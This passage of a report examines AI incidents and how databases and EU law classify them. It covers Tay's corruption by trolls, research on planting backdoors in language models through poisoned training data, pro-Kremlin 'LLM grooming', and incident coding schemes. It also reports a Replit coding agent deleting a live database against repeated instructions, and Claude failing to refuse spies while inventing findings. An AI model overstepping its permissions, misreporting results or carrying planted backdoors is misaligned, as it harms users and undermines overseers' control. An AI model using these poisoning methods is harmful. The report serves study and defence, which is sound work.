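The figures therefore suggest only that prompt injection is easy to demonstrate and has few known victims, while agents' own mistakes have many. They cannot show that injection is harmless, because the thefts it makes possible are among the hardest to detect.

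Existing arrangements for repair may not cover an agent that does damage without being attacked, because CVE numbers and most security bounties are for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the passwords for live systems out of an agent's reach, which would protect a database from the agent's own errors as well as from instructions in a stranger's email.

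## Microsoft's Tay and the poisoning of training data

The hostile email in EchoLeak could affect only the answers Copilot wrote while reading it. Data poisoning changes the model itself, so its effect can last as long as anyone uses the model. The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew within a day.

### A day on Twitter

Tay imitated an American teenager, and its profile read "the more you talk the smarter Tay gets". *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016) explains that Microsoft designed Tay to develop its conversation by analysing the tweets people sent it and incorporating their language.

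A few hours after the launch, someone posted a link to Tay on the message board 4chan and urged others to bombard it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages, according to a retrospective in the AI Incident Database. Tay soon denied the Holocaust and praised Hitler. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. Fortune (2016) reports that a week later the company put Tay back online by mistake during testing and had to silence it again.

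Many of the worst tweets involved no learning. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) points out that if a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it would post whatever the user typed next. Users who did this were misusing a simple function. Tay wrote other offensive tweets without being told what to say. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler.

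Only what Tay learned from the trolls counts as data poisoning, and it is unclear how much that was. The Gervais reply may have come from the public data that Microsoft used to build Tay before launch. PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated, but Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the public does not know whether Microsoft built the repeat function or Tay learned it.

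A programmer can delete a chatbot's repeat function, but to undo what the chatbot has learned, the company has to find the messages it learned from or restore an earlier copy.

### What Microsoft apologised for

In two of its statements, Microsoft treated the Tay episode as misuse. In the first, it said that some of Tay's responses were "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". In another, quoted in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017), it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

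In the blog post *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, described a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. But he also admitted a "critical oversight" and wrote, "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time."

Lee was describing an incident that involved both attackers' misuse and the developer's failure, several years before most companies talked about chatbots this way. But his apology was narrower than it sounds, because it covered the failure to foresee one kind of abuse and not the decision to let strangers teach a chatbot that spoke in public under Microsoft's name. He also promised to fix "the specific vulnerability", which described the problem too narrowly as a single flaw that engineers could fix.

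Miller and colleagues disagree with that last point. They argue that software which learns from the public is always vulnerable in this way, so its developer should expect trouble even without knowing what form it will take. They think Microsoft's staff should at least have monitored Tay during its first 24 hours to keep offensive tweets from reaching the public.

Microsoft also had a specific warning from a year earlier, when the website publisher Gawker Media got a Coca-Cola bot to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*, according to Fortune. Lee wrote that Microsoft had filtered Tay's data and stress-tested it, and the company had run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China with great success. But Fortune notes that XiaoIce had learned from a heavily censored internet, where the authorities would probably have shut down any trolls. Its good behaviour was therefore poor evidence of how Tay would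 behave on Twitter.

Scherer observed that the press had mostly blamed the trolls. He had some sympathy for designers, because restricting what a system can learn may keep out good material along with the bad. But he thought it impractical to blame the people a system learns from, because its behaviour may come from thousands of small contributions, and some contributors may not know they are teaching it. He predicted that the law would eventually require developers to guard their systems against corruption.

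Bryson (2016) held Microsoft responsible for Tay and praised the company for accepting responsibility. *Bot authoring is not tool building* answers a colleague who had compared bots to Photoshop, whose maker nobody blames for users' pictures. Bryson argues that if Microsoft had sold a kit for making bots, people might condemn the customers who made abusive ones, but Tay was a single bot that Microsoft had made and invited the public to talk to.

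### How little poison a model needs

Developers now mostly finish training a model before they release it, so a poisoner has to publish something and wait for a developer to collect it.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they learn from so much text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

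The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. An earlier experiment had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for this model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

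The behaviour they planted was fairly harmless. The models produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise wrote normally. In smaller experiments, they also made a model switch from English to German, and used fine-tuning to make one comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant.

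In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor planted in pretraining data can survive later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that operates a computer. The backdoor was designed to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker on the user's machine when a trigger appeared. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model did this at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With the other kind, the figure for the largest model was 10.5%.

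Ordinary testing did not reveal the problem. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. None of the poisoned models ran the command on a separate set of everyday tasks.

Hu and colleagues got their main results with about 100 million tokens of poison, far more than the earlier study's 250 documents. The largest model still sometimes ran the command when they used only about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier amount. Both studies used models much smaller than today's leading ones, so the amount needed to poison those remains uncertain.

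### Poison that passes inspection

A developer who tests each batch of data before using it can still miss poisoning, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues show in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). They fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 poisoned examples linked to a harmless habit, answering in German, and the model never showed the habit. When they trained the original model on the same examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German 72% of the time when a trigger appeared, and never when it didn't.

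They think the clean data works by providing a contrast. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears with the same kind of task, so those examples alone don't show whether the habit goes with the trigger or the task. The clean examples contain the same kind of task without the trigger or the habit, which leaves the trigger as the best predictor of the habit.

The effect was weaker for a harmful trait. After Clarke and colleagues added clean data, the share of harmful or hostile answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under a particular instruction and stayed below 5% under an ordinary one. They tested only small models, mostly by fine-tuning, with poison they made themselves. Clean data on unrelated subjects usually had little or no effect. Still, a publisher could honestly test a dataset, find nothing wrong and pass it to a developer whose own clean data then brings out the backdoor.

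Checking each stage of training separately can also mislead. After the first stage, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, then on people's judgements of which answers are better, and they may buy the two sets from different suppliers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the examples and found that training on clean judgements appeared to remove the backdoor. When they also poisoned some of the judgements, the backdoor returned, even at levels where poisoning either set alone had little effect.

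### Propaganda written for machines

The poisoning researchers have looked for on the open web is cruder than in these experiments. The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Its main aim was apparently to get into AI training data, since few people read the sites. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, calls this "LLM grooming".

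Some of the network's articles have reached Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as a source of text. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, reports that the archive held 37 of the network's English articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny number compared with the two billion or so pages in each monthly release.

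It is harder to establish whether any model has learned from those articles. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, but its training data ended in December 2023, before most of the articles existed. When given the opening sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the article almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that campaign's pages.

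DFRLab's conclusion that somebody has already compromised AI training data goes further than its evidence. The test shows that the model memorised an RT article, but the model might not repeat the article's claims in answer to an ordinary question. RT also writes for human readers, so the article could have entered the training data without anyone intending to poison a model.

Studies of chatbots' answers mostly measure something other than the poisoning of training data. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. The paper's own test of four chatbots found that 21 of 416 answers (5%) supported the disinformation.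 Links to Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in answers about obscure claims that reputable sources had not covered.

These chatbots search the web as they answer, so a false article can mislead them even if the model never trained on it. A company can prevent this by blocking the website. DFRLab says that if the model has learned the material, the only remedy is to retrain it completely. That may be too pessimistic. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors, though complete retraining would be more reliable.

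### Many people who could have checked

**Example – a backdoor in an accounts assistant**

A nonprofit publishes an archive of web pages. A developer trains a model on the archive and releases the weights. A software company fine-tunes the model on sample invoices and sells it to small firms as an accounts assistant.

Two years after a stranger planted the poisoned pages, a clerk opens an invoice that happens to contain the trigger phrase. The assistant changes the bank details on a payment, and the clerk's employer loses the money.

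By then the pages have disappeared from the web, the developer has moved on to a newer model, and the software company has never seen the original data.

The clerk did nothing wrong, and the stranger has no account to ban and may never be identified. The delay also makes the cause hard to trace. Meta could count the Instagram takeovers because it had recent records of password resets. An investigator in the clerk's case would need to know what data the model had been trained on two years earlier. To confirm that the poisoned pages caused the loss, someone might have to retrain the model without them.

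Four parties had some chance to prevent the loss, and each can repair only part of the problem.

| Party | What it could have checked | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the archive | Known propaganda sites, and sudden floods of pages from one source | Future releases, but not copies that others have downloaded |
| Developer of the model | The full mix of training data, and how the finished model behaves | Its next model; it cannot recall weights it has published |
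| Company that fine-tuned the model | Its own examples, and how the model behaves in its product | Its own product, by retraining or changing to another model |
| Firm that uses the assistant | Very little beyond everyday results | The assistant's permissions, for example by having a person approve any change of bank details |

Under this arrangement, each party can easily assume that another has done the checking. The publisher can say that it only offers an archive and that developers choose what to use. The developer can say that the fine-tuner should have tested the final product, but the fine-tuner would have had to guess the trigger. The developer had the best opportunity to catch the poison because only it saw all the original data and decided what to train on. The firm using the assistant had the least opportunity, but the repair it can make costs the least and works even if nobody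 finds the backdoor.

### Whether the developer is to blame for choosing the data

Some people would call poisoning the clearest developer failure of all the attacks. The developer collects the hostile text itself, when it chooses, and trains on it, whereas in a jailbreak or an injection an outsider supplies the text while the product is running. The attacker also has to act first, as Souly and colleagues point out, so the developer can examine both the data and the finished model before release.

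Developers can filter out sources that are already notorious. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing the Pravda network and other websites under European Union sanctions from the model's training data. Its developers believed that no other developer had filtered for state propaganda in this way before. If so, the others skipped a fairly easy precaution.

The usual reply is that nobody can inspect data on this scale. A person reading nonstop at an ordinary speed would need roughly 1,500 years to get through the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the 2025 study, and leading models train on far more. Software can check text faster, but only for problems it has been designed to detect. A list of banned websites misses material that arrives through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia's contributors had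 steadily cited the network as a source. Few developers would want to exclude Wikipedia. *Homeopathic Learning* adds that examples can pass inspection and still do harm when combined with others.

This reply excuses a developer for missing a particular document, but not for taking no precautions. A flour mill can't examine every grain either, but people still expect it to know its suppliers, sieve the grain, test samples and keep records that allow a recall. A developer can similarly record where its data came from, filter known bad sources and test the complete mixture. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes the further precaution of rewriting training text before a model learns from it. European Union law already names data poisoning among the attacks that providers of high-risk AI systems must guard against, where appropriate.

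By this standard, Tay was a clear developer failure, because Microsoft let the public teach a chatbot and publish through it with too little supervision. A developer that had taken all these precautions and still missed a well-hidden backdoor would be much less at fault than Microsoft, and less at fault than Meta, which failed to compare two email addresses. That developer would still be best placed to retrain the model, and only it could tell everyone who had built on the model which data to distrust.

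## How incident databases record such cases

People who want to know how often jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning succeed, and against whose products, depend mostly on public databases of AI incidents. Editors and software compile these databases largely from news reports and sort each incident into categories. If the categories treat an attacker's misuse and a system's failure as alternatives, an incident that involved both may be recorded with only one cause.

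### The OECD's definition and reporting form

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an AI incident if the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to one of four kinds of harm. These are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Because use and malfunction both qualify, the OECD can classify an event as an incident without deciding which of them led to the harm.

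The choice comes up in the OECD's reporting form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible questions from four existing sources and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory. One mandatory question asks how the AI system was related to the incident. Apart from "other", the possible answers are:

- the system was the direct cause, because of a malfunction or a wrong output
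- the system played a secondary part
- the system failed to act on something it should have caught
- people relied on the system too much or intentionally misused it
- someone made a mistake in developing, operating or using the system
- the system worked as intended but broke the law.

The form allows several answers, so someone reporting the Instagram takeovers could select both a malfunction and intentional misuse. It also includes an optional question about whether anyone used the system in an unintended or wrongful way.

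None of the answers describes an attack on the AI system, so someone reporting a theft through EchoLeak would have to combine several of them or explain it under "other". One answer covers both over-reliance and deliberate misuse, so it applies to a doctor who trusts a wrong diagnosis and to a spy who misuses the system. The question about which organisation developed or deployed the system is optional, so a valid report can leave the company out.

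The OECD also runs a monitor that collects news reports automatically. Software writes a short reason for each classification, and the OECD says these reasons do not represent its official views. The entry on Instagram, *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), attributes the hijacking to a "malfunction in its security logic". The entry on the Claude Code espionage campaign, *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), describes Claude as "being misused by hackers".

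This difference is hard to justify, since attackers exploited a weak safeguard in both cases. It may come from press coverage. Most reports on the espionage campaign relied on Anthropic's own account, and Mint's headline was that the hackers had "misused Claude".

The OECD entry also gives a reason for each news article. One of these reasons mentions malfunction as well as misuse, but it is referring to Claude's tendency to invent findings, which hindered the attackers. The malfunction that helped them was Claude's failure to refuse.

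The monitor can also group articles badly. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot and xAI Grok AI Incidents* (2026) combines two unrelated events in one entry: an attack that could steal data through Microsoft's Copilot, and sexualised images made by xAI's Grok chatbot. It attributes the first to "malfunction or exploitation", which leaves open whether the attacker, the developer or both were at fault. The monitor is useful for finding news coverage but is weak evidence about causes.

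### The AI Incident Database

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, which human editors then review. The database accepts reports of near misses as well as actual harm, so a flaw like EchoLeak could qualify. It holds at least two news reports on EchoLeak, BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) and Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025).

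Outside groups contribute the classification schemes. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three:

- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, wrote one that mainly describes the harm.
- Goals, Methods and Failures covers what the system was for, what technology it used and why it failed. Coders can mark a cause as "known" or only "potential".
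- The third comes from the AI Risk Repository, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of the classification schemes to the whole AI Incident Database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 incidents had codes from the CSET scheme that year.

An earlier version of the CSET scheme allowed an incident to be classified under more than one type of failure. A "specification" failure meant that the system's behaviour did not match its designer's intentions. A "robustness" failure meant that it behaved unsafely because of its surroundings or the input it received, and an "assurance" failure meant that nobody could adequately monitor or control it. The AI Incident Database's entry on Tay, *Incident 6*, lists all three. These labels describe Microsoft's part in the episode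 well but leave out the trolls. The database's current list of schemes does not include this version.

Sean McGregor, who heads the collaborative, prefers broader classes. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a NIST workshop, McGregor (2026) divided incidents into three classes: security incidents, in which an AI system is the target; misuse, in which people cause harm on purpose; and accidents. McGregor listed Tay under security. If a company hosts a model that is not supposed to answer a certain request, and a user gets the answer anyway, McGregor counts the misuse as a security incident too. By this rule the espionage campaign belongs in both classes. The rule would not cover a gang that downloads an open-weight model and trains the refusals out of it, because nobody is hosting the model for them.

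Whether an event is classed as an attack or an accident may also affect what companies are willing to share. McGregor observes that companies already collaborate on security incidents. They also need to catalogue accidents to improve their products, but those records raise questions of product liability. A company may therefore prefer to describe an event as an attack even when its own mistake contributed more.

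### Cause and domain in the MIT scheme

According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, the causal part of the two-part MIT scheme records the entity responsible (human, AI or other), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the problem arose before or after deployment. Coders give one answer to each question. On the database's incident pages, the first question is about the "main cause", so coders have to rank the causes of a mixed incident.

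Tay's record shows how unstable that ranking can be. Software assigned its MIT codes. In the English version, the main cause is coded as AI and the outcome as unintentional, while in a Japanese version, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 6*, the main cause is coded as human and the outcome as intentional. The two sets of codes may come from different runs of the software. Both are defensible, because the trolls meant Tay to post racist tweets, Microsoft did not, and the scheme does not specify whose intention counts.

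The timing question is similarly hard to answer for data poisoning. In the earlier accounts assistant example, a stranger planted poisoned pages before the developer trained the model, but the clerk's employer lost money two years later. A coder could reasonably choose either date. MIT's incident tracker, which is based on the AI Incident Database, places only 2% of reported incidents before deployment.

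The other part of the scheme sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Subdomain 2.2 covers security vulnerabilities in AI systems and attacks on them. Domain 4 covers malicious actors, and includes cyberattacks (4.2) and fraud (4.3). Subdomain 7.3 covers lack of capability or robustness. If a fraudster jailbreaks a poorly protected chatbot and uses it to defraud pensioners, the case would fit 2.2, 4.3 and 7.3.

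### A jailbreak in two places

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) applied the MIT domains to 9,001 incidents since 2016, compiled from records in the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC. They wanted to find out whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that later occurred. They needed a label that would fit both an incident and a sentence in a company's filing, so their codebook gives each incident exactly one subdomain.

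The codebook lists jailbreaks, prompt injection, model theft and poisoning under 2.2 as attacks on the AI system itself. For close calls, coders apply a series of rules in order. Under the first rule, an incident goes to domain 4 if a person deliberately used AI to do harm, and to domain 3 (misinformation) or domain 7 if the system failed "on its own".

Under these rules, a jailbreak counts as an attack on an AI system, but it can count as malicious use if the attacker uses it against somebody else. This distinction affects the study's totals, because Allmendinger and colleagues group attacks on AI systems (2.2) with false information (3.1) and lack of robustness (7.3) as "system failures", but include nothing from malicious use (domain 4). The same jailbreak may therefore count as a system failure in one incident and not in another, depending on what the attacker did with it.

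A separate field partly makes up for this by recording whether someone used the system contrary to its intended purpose and, if so, whether that was the deployer, a user or a third party. Under the codebook, coders must judge the use that led to the harm, whether or not the system worked, so an incident can be a system failure in one field and misuse in another.

The Instagram case fits this description. Its published code is 2.2, for system failure. The study gives it no misuse code, but the codebook's rules point to misuse by a third party, because thieves took over other people's accounts with a tool meant for recovering one's own.

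The study's published code for where a harm first arose also supports this reading. Of the 796 system failures the study compared with companies' filings, 730 arose in the system's own output or behaviour. The Instagram case is instead coded as "human interaction", a class that includes exploitation by users. The published codes therefore already classify the takeovers as both a failure of Meta's system and something people did to it.

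The 2.2 classification is still debatable because the thieves deliberately used Meta's chatbot to harm particular people. Under the first rule, that would be malicious use, probably 4.3. The coders may not have found the choice difficult, since the thieves' first target was Meta's own system.

### The five incidents in each scheme

In the table, "published" marks a code that appears in a database or study. The other entries come from applying each scheme's written rules to the facts of the case, and another coder might apply them differently. The last column refers to Bieringer and colleagues' form for AI security incidents, which records the attacker's intent separately from the root cause.

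| Incident | OECD | AI Incident Database: who deployed the system | MIT: main cause and intent | Allmendinger and colleagues: risk type and misuse | Bieringer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram takeovers | Malfunction (published) | Meta, Instagram and hackers (published) | Human, intentional | 2.2, attack on an AI system (published); misuse by a third party | The thieves' intent and the missing check |
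| Claude Code espionage | Misuse (published) | The attackers, under three names (published) | Human, intentional | 4.2, cyberattack; misuse by the deployer | The jailbreak, but not the break-ins |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Direct cause or secondary part, as alleged; misuse in dispute | OpenAI | AI, unintentional, on the parents' account | 1.2, toxic content, or 5.1, unsafe use; misuse in dispute | The workaround, though "attacker" is the wrong word |
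| EchoLeak | Hazard | Microsoft or its business customers | Human, intentional, if a criminal had used it | Excluded without known harm; otherwise 2.2 and misuse by a third party | The failed safeguards, with no known harm |
| Tay | Malfunction and misuse | Microsoft and Taybot (published) | AI, unintentional, or human, intentional (both published) | 1.2, toxic content, or 2.2; misuse by users | The trolls' intent and Microsoft's design |

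The third column shows a practical problem with the AI Incident Database, which records who developed a system, who deployed it and whom it harmed, but has no field for an attacker. The editors have dealt with this in different ways. *Incident 1510* lists the hackers as deployers of Meta's chatbot, alongside Meta and Instagram. *GTG-1002* lists the spies as deployers of Claude Code, and Anthropic only as its developer. Tay's record doesn't list the trolls as deployers, and includes them, if at all, among the "Twitter Users" whom Tay harmed.

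Allmendinger and colleagues reject the database's answer for Instagram and name only Meta, as both provider and deployer. They follow the European Union's AI Act, which defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority. Their answer is better for identifying who was responsible for the chatbot, because misusing it did not put the hackers in charge of it. But it leaves the hackers off the list of parties, although code 2.2 still shows that somebody attacked the system.

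Under the same definition, the spies do count as the deployer of Claude Code, because they ran it for their own operation. A search by deployer therefore returns the Instagram takeovers under Meta but does not return the espionage campaign under Anthropic.

The subdomain assigned to Tay decides which total it adds to. Under 2.2, it would be a system failure. Under 1.2, its code in the AI Incident Database, Allmendinger and colleagues would probably count it as a "representational harm", their term for discrimination or toxic content that affects a group. If a coder applied the first rule strictly and put Tay in domain 4, it would count as neither.

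The Raine case fits the codebook worst. It qualifies as an incident because the codebook accepts harm alleged in a lawsuit, but the rules for close calls don't settle whether it belongs under exposure to self-harm content (1.2) or unsafe dependence on a chatbot (5.1). A coder who accepted OpenAI's account could also choose 2.2, where the codebook puts jailbreaks. To fill in the misuse field, the coder would have to decide whether a teenager confiding in ChatGPT was using it for its intended purpose, which is close to what the parents and OpenAI are arguing about in court. The codebook instructs coders not to judge whether a misuse was foreseeable, which keeps that legal question out of the field.

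The study would exclude EchoLeak if the OECD's monitor were the only source for it, because the study uses that monitor's entries only when harm actually occurred. This is reasonable in a study of harm, but readers can't tell from the count how many weaknesses researchers found and vendors repaired before any criminal used them. The monitor does cover such discoveries. For instance, the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes another injection flaw in Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft repaired.

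### Who disappears from the record

Malicious actors and misuse is the largest domain, with 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents (43%), and it is also the largest in MIT's tracker. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named "AI actor", meaning an organisation that provided or deployed the system, in 1,706 of the 3,828 (45%). Those records therefore identify no company that could be asked to fix the system.

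The label can make these gaps harder to notice, but it does not cause them. A news story about a deepfake scam may say only that criminals "used AI", perhaps because neither the victim nor the police know which product it was. Most of the malicious incidents in MIT's tracker involve fraud, scams and the manipulation of particular people, and the most common purpose of the AI systems in the tracker is making deepfake videos. A report of a fraud can seem complete once it has a fraudster and a victim, even if it doesn't name the product, whereas a report of a malfunction would be obviously incomplete without that name.

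The gaps also make it impossible to apply the test for a mixed incident. If nobody knows which tool made a deepfake, nobody can find out whether the tool had safeguards or whether the fraudster had to get past them. Some of the 1,706 may be misuse alone, committed with a tool that worked as its developer intended, while others may involve a jailbreak.

Missing names have a large effect on the rest of the study. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare an incident with a company's warnings to investors only if the company filed reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. They could do this for 1,901 incidents. Malicious use falls from 43% of all incidents to 8% of these, while the domain for AI safety, failures and limitations rises from 13% to 30%. By these percentages, about half the incidents in the safety domain could be compared, but only about 4%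 of the malicious ones. Missing names only partly explain this, because private companies such as OpenAI did not file such reports.

Among the incidents in the database, companies' filings covered the risk type of 67% of system failures and about 58% of fraud and scams. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the cost of a scam falls on its victims and rarely reaches the company whose system the scammer misused, partly because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

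The Instagram case is coded 2.2, so the researchers looked for a warning about attacks on AI systems. They found one in Meta's annual report of January 2026, which mentions prompt injection, and counted the risk as disclosed. If they had coded the case as fraud, they would have had to look for a different warning.

They also criticise Meta for adding AI agents to its warning without acknowledging that the risk had materialised. If they mean the filing they compare in this case, the criticism is unfair, because Meta made that filing on 30 April, 13 days after the takeovers began but a month before it says it discovered them.

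The study counts one continuous episode as one incident, however many victims it has, so the 20,225 possible Instagram takeovers count the same as a scam with a single victim. Malicious use accounts for 43% of recorded incidents, but its share of the harm may be different. The databases also depend on the press, which reports most on large companies in the English-speaking world. By contrast, in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, which covers only AI agents, most of the cases that harmed real users involved no attacker.

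### How well coders agree

Researchers usually test a classification by having two coders label the same cases. Raw agreement can mislead, because coders who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agree on 90% of cases and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

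Allmendinger and colleagues used two AI models as coders. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently labelled a tenth of them. On 100 incidents, Opus 5.5 and a human coder reached a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. The two models' agreement, measured three times, varied by field:

| Field | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Risk type | 0.88–0.90 |
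| Who provided the system | 0.86–0.92 |
| Who or what suffered the harm | 0.76–0.83 |
| Where the harm first arose | 0.73–0.80 |
| Who deployed the system | 0.66–0.84 |

These figures are high for work of this kind. The lowest is for the deployer field, where the AI Incident Database and the study record the Instagram hackers differently. The published figures do not cover the misuse field, so it is unclear how consistently coders can tell misuse from intended use.

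MIT reports a similar result for its tracker, whose software agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT still advises treating the patterns as indicative, and the contradictory codes for Tay support that advice.

Agreement shows that coders apply a rule consistently, but the rule may still leave something out. Two coders who both put deliberate harm first will agree that the espionage campaign was a cyberattack, and neither will use the risk type to record that Claude's refusals failed. The two models also come from the same developer, so they may tend to judge cases in similar ways. The check against a human coder partly guards against this, though it covered only 100 of the 9,001 incidents.

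### One label or several fields

Giving each incident a single label has advantages. Every incident counts once, so the totals add up, and readers can easily see whether one kind of incident is becoming more common. A single label also lets researchers compare incidents with other data, as Allmendinger and colleagues did with company filings. It is quick to assign, which matters when a database receives thousands of reports.

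The main drawback is that the rule for borderline cases can determine the result. Allmendinger and colleagues publish their rules, so a reader can see how they classified jailbreaks, but people will usually share a chart of the totals without the codebook.

**Example – one set of incidents, two budgets**

A regulator has records of 100 incidents. In 30 of them, somebody got past a chatbot's safeguards. In 20 of those 30, the person then used the chatbot to defraud people.

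The regulator's database allows one label per incident, and its rules give priority to deliberate harm when more than one label fits. The regulator therefore labels the 20 frauds as malicious use, which leaves 10 incidents labelled as attacks on AI systems. It concludes that weak safeguards matter in a tenth of incidents and spends most of its budget on catching fraudsters.

A second regulator has the same records but with a separate field for bypassed safeguards. It finds 30 such cases and decides to test chatbots as well.

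Separate fields also have drawbacks. They take more work to fill in, which is why Perset and colleagues made only seven of their 29 questions mandatory. They also give coders more chances to disagree. If two coders agree on each of five fields 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on the whole record only 59% of the time. Percentages can also add up to more than 100%, because one incident can count as both an attack and a failure. A company can then quote the number of attacks while its critics quote the number of failures from the same table.

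A more serious limit is that extra fields may stay empty, because outsiders rarely know enough to fill them in. Adding questions to the form would not help with the 1,706 malicious incidents in which nobody has identified the company.

For mixed incidents, though, a single label is worse than an empty field, because readers can at least see from an empty field that something is unknown. A database can keep one label for its totals and add a few fields for causes that allow "unknown" as an answer. Allmendinger and colleagues come close to this. Their two fields work well for the Instagram incident, where 2.2 records the attack on the system and the misuse field can record that outsiders carried it out.

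The same two fields work less well for the espionage campaign. Its codes would be 4.2 and misuse by the deployer. Spies using a model with no safeguards would get the same codes, so the record would not show that Claude was supposed to refuse. An added field for whether the attacker got past a safeguard (yes, no or unknown) would fill this gap. A search for beaten safeguards would then find the campaign whether its main label was an attack on an AI system or malicious use. Coders already have to provide nearly the same fact under McGregor's rule about hosted models.

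## European Union law: reporting, repair and compensation

In European Union law, the wording of a definition can decide whether a company must report an attack, repair its product or pay the people harmed. Changing an incident's code from misuse to malfunction in a database doesn't oblige anyone to act. The three laws that matter most are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and the models inside them; the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices; and the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation for people harmed by defective products.

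Several of these rules are only weeks or months old, and others do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the AI Act, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act: duties on the most capable general-purpose models, including incident reports | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
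| AI Act: incident reports for high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper, later in practice |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reports of exploited vulnerabilities | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act: ban on systems that make certain sexual images | 2 December 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026, for products that reach the market from then on |
| AI Act: robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
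| Cyber Resilience Act: security requirements and repairs | 11 December 2027 |

### Which incidents a provider must report

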